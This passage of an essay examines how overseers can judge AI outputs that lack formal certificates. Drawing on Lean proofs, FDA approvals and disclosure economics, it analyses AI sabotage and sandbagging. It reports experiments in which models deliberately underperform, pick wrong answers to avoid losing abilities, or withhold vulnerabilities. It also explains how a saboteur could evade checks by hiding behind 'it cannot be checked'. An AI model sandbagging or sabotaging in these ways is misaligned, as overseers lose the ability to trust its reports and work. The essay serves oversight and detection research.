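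The value of *c* also differs between subjects, because Mathlib lacks definitions that some subjects need. Suppose half of the 1,000 outputs are in a subject where *c* is 98%, half are in one where it is 0%, and 90% are correct in both. An uncertified output is then correct 15% of the time in the first subject and 90% of the time in the second. An overseer who pooled the two subjects would get 82%, which is far too high for the first. The formula also relies on the AI system not withholding certificates it could have supplied.

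### How sure is sure enough?

Let *G* be the gain from acting on a correct output, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *q* the probability that the output is correct. If doing nothing gains and loses nothing, acting is worthwhile on average when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, which is the same as

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to a company's booking software. If the change is correct, it saves 10 hours of work. If it is wrong, staff lose 5 hours noticing the problem and restoring the old version. Accepting the change saves time on average if its chance of being correct is above 5/15, or about 33%, so the company should accept a change with a 64% chance of being correct but not one with a 15% chance.

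Suppose the system proposes permanently deleting records it identified as duplicates. Deleting them also saves 10 hours if the system is right, but if it is wrong, staff need 1,000 hours to reconstruct them. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, so even a typical output of a system that is right 90% of the time falls well short.

The company may also be able to pay an expert to settle the question first. At 64%, accepting the software change gains about 4.6 hours on average. With an expert's verdict, the company would accept only correct changes and gain 6.4 hours on average, so the verdict is worth up to 1.8 hours. The company would not delete the records without a verdict, so a verdict on the deletion is worth the full 6.4 hours. If experts are scarce, they should therefore review irreversible actions first.

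Overseers can often reduce *L* instead of raising *q*. A backup would make the deletion about as harmless as the software change. Buzzard explains on Xena that he examined Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem by running the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

The decision rule is hardest to use when the threshold is very high. Supporting a claim of 99.99% reliability takes about 30,000 error-free audits, by the rule of three. The decision rule also applies to only one action at a time. If a company accepts 1,000 software changes that share a hidden flaw, they may all fail together and do much more damage than 1,000 separate failures would. In that case, *L* should be the loss from the whole batch.

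### Should overseers accept only proofs?

As *L* grows relative to *G*, the threshold approaches 100%, and eventually only a certificate is enough. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro took this position on advanced AI in "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023). They argued that a very capable system may find a weakness that every test missed, but that no system can do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed building AI systems and hardware that come with machine-checkable proofs that they meet human requirements. An untrusted AI system can write these proofs, because people need to trust only the short program that checks them.

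In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such approaches. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker certificates, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

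Miranda (2026) makes a similar case for Lean in *Asking the Right Question*. He argues that models write faster than anyone can read, so people should check the short formal statement and let Lean's kernel check the long proof. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026, Miranda concluded that informal expert review could not keep up. He accepts that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but expects that most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed in mathematics.

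Critics reply that the claims that matter most can't be proved, even if somebody can write them down. A proof about the physical world covers only a model of it, and Andrew Dickson argued in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough for strong proofs about what an AI system will do in the physical world. In Miranda's own example, even a good formal definition of love wouldn't establish whether two particular people love each other, because that requires facts about them that no kernel can supply. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between written and Lean proofs, which raise a related doubt within mathematics.

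Whether it makes sense to accept only proofs depends on how good the checkers are. In the software example, a company that rejects all uncertified changes loses 10 hours for each correct one and saves 5 for each wrong one. If *c* is 80%, it rejects 180 correct changes and 100 wrong ones, and is 1,300 hours worse off than if it had accepted them. If *c* is 98%, it is 320 hours better off. If no certificates are possible, it rejects everything and is 8,500 hours worse off. So a proof-only policy makes sense even for low stakes where checkers are excellent, as they may soon be for much of mathematics and some software, but it loses far more than it saves where no proof is possible.

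High stakes don't always justify waiting for proof. If a patient will die without treatment, *G* is very large too. When *G* equals *L*, the threshold is only 50%, however large both are.

The third position is to match reliance to the stakes and the evidence, as the threshold does. Many mathematicians now recommend something like it. Thirty-two met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", with subject experts guiding the formal libraries. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reflects a concern that AI systems make subtle errors, and Scientific American notes that policies of extra scrutiny for AI proofs can help catch them.

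### Theorems with a condition attached

Mathematicians have long worked with uncertified claims by stating them as assumptions. Before November 2026, many theorems began "Assume the Riemann hypothesis" or assumed its generalized version. The proof of such a theorem certifies only that the conclusion follows from the assumption, and this holds even if the assumption is false. Anyone who uses the conclusion on its own knowingly accepts the risk that it is false.

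In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its results were guaranteed only if the unproven generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Cryptographers, who need large primes, did not have to take that risk. In 1980 Michael Rabin published a version that makes random choices and has a small, known chance of error instead of depending on the hypothesis. Each round lets through a number that isn't prime at most one time in four, so 20 rounds reduce the chance of a mistake to less than one in a trillion.

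The proof of November 2026 covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the version Miller's test needs, so the test is no longer conditional. Christopher Hooley's conditional theorem of 1967 concerns how often a number such as 2 has powers that leave every nonzero remainder on division by a prime. Hooley assumed the hypothesis for a wider class of functions, so the November proof does not by itself remove his condition. Readers can tell the two cases apart only because Miller and Hooley each recorded exactly what they had assumed.

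An overseer who would take the same action whether or not a claim is true does not need to certify it. Mathematicians similarly proved Carl Friedrich Gauss's conjecture about class numbers without knowing whether a generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Erich Hecke showed that the conjecture follows if the hypothesis is true, and by 1934 Hans Heilbronn, building on work by Max Deuring and Louis Mordell, had shown that it also follows if the hypothesis is false.

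### Approval before the evidence is complete

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that makes a real benefit reasonably likely. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw approval if those trials fail.

Withdrawing an approval can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from a large trial showed in 2019 that it didn't help, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish a trial that might lead to its withdrawal. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval.

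Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that, of 46 cancer drug uses to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. If 43% were the true chance that such a drug works, approving it would be worthwhile only if the loss from a useless drug were less than about three-quarters of the gain from a useful one. The true share may be higher, because some of the other drugs may work without having shown it yet. The agency can withdraw an approval, but that doesn't restore the year a patient may have spent taking a useless drug instead of a better one.

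Mathematics journals face lower stakes. After referees could not finish checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part for correctness as usual. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against rounding, programming and hardware errors. The authors must also supply their code and its output, so readers can continue checking after publication.

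### Releasing proofs that nobody understands

In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release hundreds of AI-generated proofs. It had approached several mathematicians about joining an external board, but they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine members accept no payment for the work. They asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies.

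AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For companies that continue, it recommends different treatment depending on whether a person understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, the usual norms apply: a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it, the company should:

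- search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and cite them
- rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning and the estimated cost
- formalize the proof as far as possible

If formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, the company may release the paper anyway but should clearly state how much of it has been formalized. This policy is reasonable for publication, since a mistaken paper can be withdrawn and wastes little more than readers' time, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to run the AI system's code in an aircraft.

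AGMAI also wants companies to report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. This matters because any attempt can produce a false proof. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced claimed full or partial solutions to 372. If 1% of its attempts had produced convincing but false proofs, those 40 proofs would be about 11% of the claimed solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. At that rate, false proofs from 1% of attempts would be only about 2% of the claimed solutions.

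OpenAI followed some of this advice. It disclosed the number of attempts and estimated the computing cost, but it published prompts for only ten results. It also put the papers in its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

### Keeping track of uncertified premises

A correct argument may depend on an earlier result that nobody has certified. In Lean, an author can state such a result as an axiom, and an axiom audit will then list it. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) describes a formal proof about finite fields that assumes two published results in this way. If somebody found a mistake in either result, readers would know at once that the new theorem was in doubt.

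Readers of an ordinary paper have to trace its premises by hand. Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich's theorem of 1970 implies that no such method exists, but the same question for solutions in fractions remained open. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 62-page paper arguing that there is no method for fractions either. The argument relies on two other papers in the same release, one about elliptic curves and the other about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the release, listed the 62-page paper as not formalized and both companion papers as unverified.

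If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being correct and their errors were independent, the whole argument would have a 73% chance of being correct. Shared errors, which affect agreement between AI systems differently, would raise this chance, though never above 90%, because the papers would tend to be right or wrong together. But one mistake could then also invalidate every later paper that uses them.

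In *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) explained what the companion papers contribute. The one about elliptic curves lets OpenAI avoid assuming that certain groups associated with these curves are finite. The other leads to a much weaker version of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers with *a* + *b* = *c*. Kozachinskiy and colleagues instead assumed that the groups are finite, that the full abc conjecture is true, and that a third conjecture, about prime numbers, is also true. This gave them a shorter proof of a stronger result. Readers who doubt the new papers can therefore rely on well-known conjectures instead.

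The stronger result is a definition that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions by whether a polynomial equation has a solution. It turns any question about whole-number solutions into one about solutions in fractions. A method for deciding whether equations have solutions in fractions would then also work for whole numbers, and Matiyasevich's theorem rules out such a method for whole numbers. Two AI-generated preprints proposed such a definition on November 5. Farhangi's depended on OpenAI's three papers being correct, while Glazer's was self-contained. Burungale's *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ* (2026) later gave a much more accessible proof, written with AI assistance.

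Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* that, as of November 19, they knew of nobody who had verified OpenAI's proof, but they considered it safe to assume that Burungale's was complete. The answer to Hilbert's question for fractions is therefore no, whether or not OpenAI's proof is correct.

Burungale's proof doesn't certify the two companion papers or other results that rely on them. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, used OpenAI's methods to show that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a rational solution, even for equations with 48 unknowns. Sun states exactly which of OpenAI's results the argument depends on.

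| Result | Uncertified premises | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no method exists for fractions | Two companion papers | Not yet verified |
| Farhangi: a definition of the whole numbers | OpenAI's three papers | Conditional |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues: a definition of the whole numbers | Three well-known conjectures | Conditional |
| Glazer: a definition of the whole numbers | None | Further checks under way |
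| Burungale: a definition of the whole numbers | None | Considered complete by Pasten and Vidaux |
| Sun: no method exists even with 48 unknowns | Results from OpenAI's papers | Conditional |

Information like this is easily lost when papers cite one another. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026), another November preprint, opens by stating that OpenAI proved the result for fractions. Someone who read only that sentence would not know that the answer has firmer support than OpenAI's proof does. If someone found a mistake in the Fontaine–Mazur paper, Sun's result might need a new proof, but the answer to Hilbert's question for fractions would not change.

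## Can an AI hide errors, sabotage or withheld effort behind "it cannot be checked"?

Yes, because some correct outputs have no certificate, and a dishonest AI can say its output cannot be checked just as an honest one would.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to write software that controls a pump, with a Lean proof that the pressure never exceeds a safe limit. The system delivers the software without a proof and explains that Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to describe how water flows through the pipes. The software may be correct and the explanation true. But the company could receive the same message in three other cases:

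- The software contains a flaw that the system hasn't noticed. Its attempts at a proof failed because of the flaw, and it wrongly blamed the library. This is an honest error.
- The system put the flaw there deliberately and gave a reason that would discourage anyone from attempting a proof. This is sabotage.
- The system could have written the missing definitions and the proof but chose not to. This is sandbagging, and the software itself may be fine.

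In each case, the company sees software that passes its ordinary tests and a plausible reason why there is no proof. The cases differ in what the system knew and intended, which the company can't tell from the message. Even if the company confirms that Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, the software may still be flawed.

Honest errors certainly happen, and the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers looks like one.

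### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than a buyer and decides what to reveal. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $9,000, with every value equally common. Each seller has an inspection report that states the car's value. Sellers can show the report for free and cannot fake it.

If nobody showed a report, buyers would pay the average, $4,500. Sellers whose cars were worth more than that would then show their reports. The remaining cars would be worth $2,250 on average, so sellers whose cars were worth more than that would show theirs too. This continues until only the owner of a worthless car has no reason to show the report. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

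The argument fails if some sellers have no report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers might keep quiet about what they know, and showed that they can hide bad news if investors think they may have no news at all. In the car market, suppose that 75 of every 100 sellers have a report. The market then settles at a price of $3,000 for a car without one:

- 50 sellers have reports showing that their cars are worth more than $3,000, and show them.
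- 25 have reports showing that their cars are worth less, and hide them. These cars are worth $1,500 on average.
- 25 have no report. Their cars are worth $4,500 on average.

Buyers can't distinguish the last two groups, so they pay $3,000, the average of $1,500 and $4,500. At that price, nobody gains by switching between showing a report and hiding it.

Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. If evidence becomes more common, so that 96 of the 100 sellers have a report, the price without one falls to $1,500, and 16 sellers hide bad reports while 4 have none. Fewer sellers are hiding something than before, but they now make up 80% of the silent sellers instead of half.

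An AI that sabotages its work is like someone selling a bad car, in that it succeeds if the overseer overvalues the output. The certificate is like the car's inspection report. If every correct output could be certified with no extra effort, the overseer could treat a missing certificate as proof that the output was wrong. But some correct outputs have no certificate, so a sabotaged output without one can be mistaken for one of them.

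In sandbagging, by contrast, the system underperforms so that the overseer will underestimate it. Even an honest system has trouble showing that it isn't doing this. It can prove that it is able to solve a problem by solving it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it was unable to. The overseer therefore can't expect honest systems to identify themselves by demonstrating their limits.

### How much of the uncertified work is sabotage?

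Take 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are sabotaged. Of the other 950, 90% are correct, which makes 855 correct outputs and 95 honest mistakes. Assume that the checker is sound and the formal statements are faithful, so that nothing wrong or sabotaged receives a certificate. The previous section's calculation treated all wrong outputs alike, but here they fall into two groups:

| Correct outputs certified | Correct but uncertified | Honest mistakes | Sabotaged | Sabotaged share of uncertified outputs |
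|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 171 | 95 | 50 | 16% |
| 98% | 17 | 95 | 50 | 31% |
| 100% | 0 | 95 | 50 | 34% |

As more correct outputs are certified, sabotaged outputs make up a larger share of the uncertified outputs. But that share reaches only 34% even when every correct output is certified, because honest mistakes don't get certificates either. Only a more accurate system would raise it much further. With 10 honest mistakes instead of 95, and 98% of correct outputs certified, about 63% of the uncertified outputs would be sabotaged.

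These shares depend heavily on the 5% rate of sabotage, which is assumed only for illustration. If one output in 1,000 were sabotaged, the 31% share would fall below 1%. An overseer who has no idea how common sabotage is can't tell how suspicious to be of a missing certificate.

A saboteur can also choose where to act. Suppose half of the 1,000 outputs are in a subject where 98% of correct outputs receive certificates, and half are in a subject where none do. If the system puts all 50 sabotaged outputs in the second subject, they make up only 10% of the uncertified outputs there. A missing certificate looks much more suspicious in the first subject, even though that subject contains no sabotage. The overseer should therefore do more independent review where certificates are unavailable, even though missing certificates are expected there.

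### What experiments show about withheld effort

Sandbagging matters most when people rely on a system's capabilities being limited. For example, METR judged that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, so hidden ability would undermine that judgement.

According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. Apparent cases also need scrutiny, since Breitner reports that the only supposed examples he had seen of agents secretly exploiting Lean bugs were publicity stunts. Much of the evidence on sandbagging therefore comes from models that researchers trained or prompted to do badly.

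*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough of these experiments, a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the password had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. The blue team had 160 hours of staff time to find out which models were sandbagging.

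It classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average. Sandbaggers were hardest to detect when the red team had trained them to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model.

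The blue team did restore the sandbaggers' full performance by training each model on a single correct demonstration of the test it was failing. This always removed the sandbagging, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training on demonstrations from other tests, on which the model had not been sandbagging, did not work.

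That last finding is a problem for work that nobody can check, because to give a correct demonstration, the overseer needs at least one example that is known to be correct and closely resembles the task. This may be possible for a long proof in a familiar subject, but it is much harder for a kind of problem that no person has solved. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear answers, and they note that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks. They also directly trained the models to underperform, so a model that learned to do so without such training might be easier or harder to catch.

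In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a motive to answer incorrectly by warning them that three correct answers would permanently remove their arithmetic abilities. GPT-4o-mini correctly worked out that 385 + 898 = 1,283, wrote that it must select an incorrect answer, and chose 1,265. The motive was explicit in its written reasoning in 99.3% of the arithmetic cases and hidden in only 0.3%. An overseer who could read that reasoning would have had little trouble detecting the sabotage, but the model was small and old by the standards of late 2026.

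*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar test with data-analysis questions that each model had already answered correctly under normal conditions. A new prompt states that a model with more than 10 correct answers out of 20 will lose the ability to plan, check its results and run code, and that the model being tested has 10 so far. Since that model answered the next question correctly before, a wrong answer now is strong evidence of sandbagging.

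These experiments document withheld effort, but they don't test whether a model would call a task uncheckable to avoid scrutiny. The researchers knew the right answers, so that excuse would have been little use. *Propensities Please* also leaves out any run in which the model submitted no answer, so a model that declined a question as unanswerable would not count as a sandbagger.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between hiding a dangerous ability in a test and holding back on work that safety depends on, such as security reviews. An overseer usually has to judge such work without knowing the right answer. In the main task, models learn to scan code for vulnerabilities and withhold only those that are hard to find. The report can look competent because it contains everything the overseer would have noticed. No reader could tell from the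 report alone whether the list was complete, and a model could truthfully say so while withholding vulnerabilities.

### Fermat's margin and Mochizuki's proof

Mathematicians have also claimed proofs that others could not check. In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote his last theorem in the margin of a book, adding that he had found a marvellous proof that the margin was too narrow to contain. Nobody has found that proof. Wiles's proof of the theorem relies on twentieth-century mathematics, and most historians think Fermat had made a mistake and perhaps noticed it later.

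Fermat was writing a note for himself, so he probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone. His theorem was correct, but the proof he said was too long for the margin was almost certainly faulty. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the missing proof that the theorem was false, or to believe that only a lack of space kept him from giving a valid proof.

The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is a better guide to what an overseer might face, because the claimant is available to answer questions. For whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor, the conjecture compares *c* with *d*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is 30 and *c* is slightly larger. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, *c* is greater than *d* raised to that exponent in only finitely many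 cases.

Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012, based on his large inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that whoever claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves. Many tried anyway, including Kiran Kedlaya. Scientific American reported that he once expected the question to be settled by 2017 but put the date further off as he studied the proof.

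In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto for long discussions with Mochizuki and concluded that the proof broke down at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but this did little to settle the dispute.

A team supported by ZEN University in Japan then set out to formalize the theory in Lean. The team includes Kedlaya, two mathematicians who had led a well-known Lean project, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others. In March 2026 the team announced that it kept getting stuck at one point. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) explains that the members could describe this point precisely but could not tell whether it was a gap in the proof or a limit of their own understanding.

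The interim report of July 17, summarized in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), did not resolve this. Many team members still can't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, because the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations are supposed to be equivalent. The team continues to suspend judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture.

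Observers disagree about what this means. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that the team found a precise gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had found one, and that the journal's referees failed. A reader of the blog replied with passages from the report that make a finer distinction. The team agrees that the diagram Scholze and Stix drew is inconsistent and that repairing it would make the result too weak to prove the conjecture. But it thinks Mochizuki's intended argument doesn't use that diagram and depends instead on a condition that the team cannot prove but does not consider obviously false. Woit answered that this changes nothing, since nobody has supplied the missing step. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) finds a gap in the theory's foundations and offers a new theory to fill it.

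Mochizuki considers the logic "rather simple" and blames a breakdown in communication. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he reports that he and his colleagues have written skeletal Lean code for the final part of the disputed step, but that it needs more detail before they can release it.

O'Neil and Woit are right that, by the ordinary standard of mathematics, a proof with an unexplained step is not yet a proof. That doesn't make the conjecture false or Mochizuki dishonest. Kozachinskiy and colleagues were still using abc as an unproved assumption in autumn 2026. After 14 years, outsiders still can't be sure whether the argument is wrong or its author has failed to explain a correct one. But they have narrowed hundreds of pages to one step, and an overseer can ask an AI system to do the same.

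### Asking for a reason that can be checked

When an AI system claims its work cannot be checked, the overseer can often check whether that is true. What the overseer should ask for depends on the reason the system gives.

If the system blames incompleteness, the overseer can ask for a proof of independence, which Lean can check. A recent proof of this kind concerns the Laver function, whose first four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4 and whose fifth is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved that, assuming an extremely strong axiom of set theory called I3, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the function has a value for every input. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes how a team repaired the proof while checking it in Lean.

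The overseer should also ask which axioms the statement is independent of. A system could truthfully prove that Peano arithmetic can't establish Goodstein's theorem and leave out that ZFC can. Some honest systems will also be unable to prove that a statement is unprovable, even when it is. If every statement that ZFC cannot prove had a proof of its unprovability in a given sound system, a program could decide whether any statement is provable in ZFC by searching for both kinds of proof at once. Church's theorem rules out such a program, so some statements are unprovable in ZFC but cannot be shown to be unprovable in that system.

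If the system says a proof can't be checked because the library lacks a definition, it should name the definition and show where the proof needs it. Anyone can search Mathlib for the definition, but it is harder to judge whether the proof needs it. For example, Mochizuki was surprised to find that Mathlib had no formal version of ZFC as a theory that one can reason about, which seemed essential for formalizing IUT. After consulting Lean experts, he concluded that the first stages of the project could probably do without it.

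The excuse that "it cannot be checked" also gets weaker as AI systems get better at building libraries. After Sol's work on class field theory, an overseer can reasonably ask a strong system to write the missing definitions itself. But a system attempting sabotage could make a definition slightly wrong, so someone else has to review the definitions.

If the system claims that a test is not feasible, it should estimate how much time and equipment the test would need. For example, the pump company might want to show that its software fails less than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, this takes 3 million hours without a failure, which 1,000 pumps could supply in about four months. With this estimate, the company can decide whether the test is worth running, and another system can check the arithmetic.

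Estimates of research effort are much less reliable. Kedlaya was too optimistic when he expected the abc dispute to end years ago, and Buzzard was too pessimistic when he thought in 2025 that formalizing class field theory was a fantasy. Honest experts can be wrong by that much in either direction, so a bad estimate isn't good evidence of dishonesty.

Whatever the reason, the overseer can ask for the nearest version of the work that a checker can handle. Fermat could not have proved his theorem for every exponent, but he left a valid argument for fourth powers. The pump system could prove that its software always opens a valve when the sensor reports high pressure, and state as an assumption how the water behaves. The company would then know which part still needs testing.

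Checking one part of the work doesn't certify the rest. A saboteur who knows which part will be checked can do that part perfectly and put the flaw elsewhere. It is safer if the overseer chooses what to check after the work is finished. Suppose a saboteur corrupts one step in each 20-step argument, and experts can check any step at some expense. Checking five random steps catches the flaw only 25% of the time. Over ten such arguments, the chance of catching at least one flaw is about 94%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing a system that sabotages repeatedly than one that waits for a single important opportunity.

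### Comparing with tasks whose answers are known

An overseer can also mix in tasks that look uncheckable to the system but that the overseer can check. A company might use theorems that its own mathematicians have proved in Lean but not yet published. If a system calls 30% of these uncheckable, while others of similar ability call 5% uncheckable, it is either less able than it seemed or withholding effort.

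Psychologists use a related method to detect patients who fake memory problems. Someone guessing on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The method didn't work because the models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer.

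A pattern like that could also expose a sandbagger, but only a clumsy one. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. The red team's imitators in the auditing game had already shown that imitation can work well.

Matched tasks have to be really comparable, and the system must not recognise them. Both conditions are hardest to meet when the system is working on a problem that no person can solve. There may be no similar problem with a known answer, and a system that does well on easier problems may still hold back on the hard one.

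### The cost of suspecting honest systems

In the example with 98% certification, 162 outputs have no certificate. An overseer who treated all of them as sabotage would be right about 50 and wrong about 112, including 17 that are correct. Honest sellers without a report lose out in a similar way in the car market. Such a seller gets $3,000 for a car worth $4,500 on average when 75% of sellers have a report, and only $1,500 when 96% have one.

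Questioning a system directly can make this worse. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had not been trained to sandbag, gave false confessions on 3 of 11 questions, including one in which it affirmed that it had been trained to underperform on certain tests. A smaller model from the same family, also without such training, gave false confessions on 6 of 11. An overseer who believed these answers would have wrongly concluded that both models had been trained to sandbag.

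It would also be a mistake for developers to punish a system during training every time it admits that something can't be checked. The system could learn to avoid tasks whose outputs can't be checked, or to supply something that only looks like a certificate, such as a Lean proof of a slightly different theorem. The overseer would then get false reassurance instead of an honest warning.

An overseer can decline to rely on an output because it is too uncertain for the stakes, without accusing anyone. But concluding that a system is sabotaging or sandbagging requires evidence about the system, such as a record of its reasoning, a capability it had denied having, or a series of excuses that turned out to be false.

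Overseers can collect the last kind of evidence by recording exactly why a system says its output cannot be checked, then returning to that reason later. For example, anyone can check the claim that Mathlib has no definition of the cycle class map, and once somebody adds the definition, the overseer can ask for the proof again. An honest system should then often be able to supply one. If a system finds a new obstacle each time somebody removes the old one, the overseer has good reason to investigate, although a run of hard problems could produce the same record.
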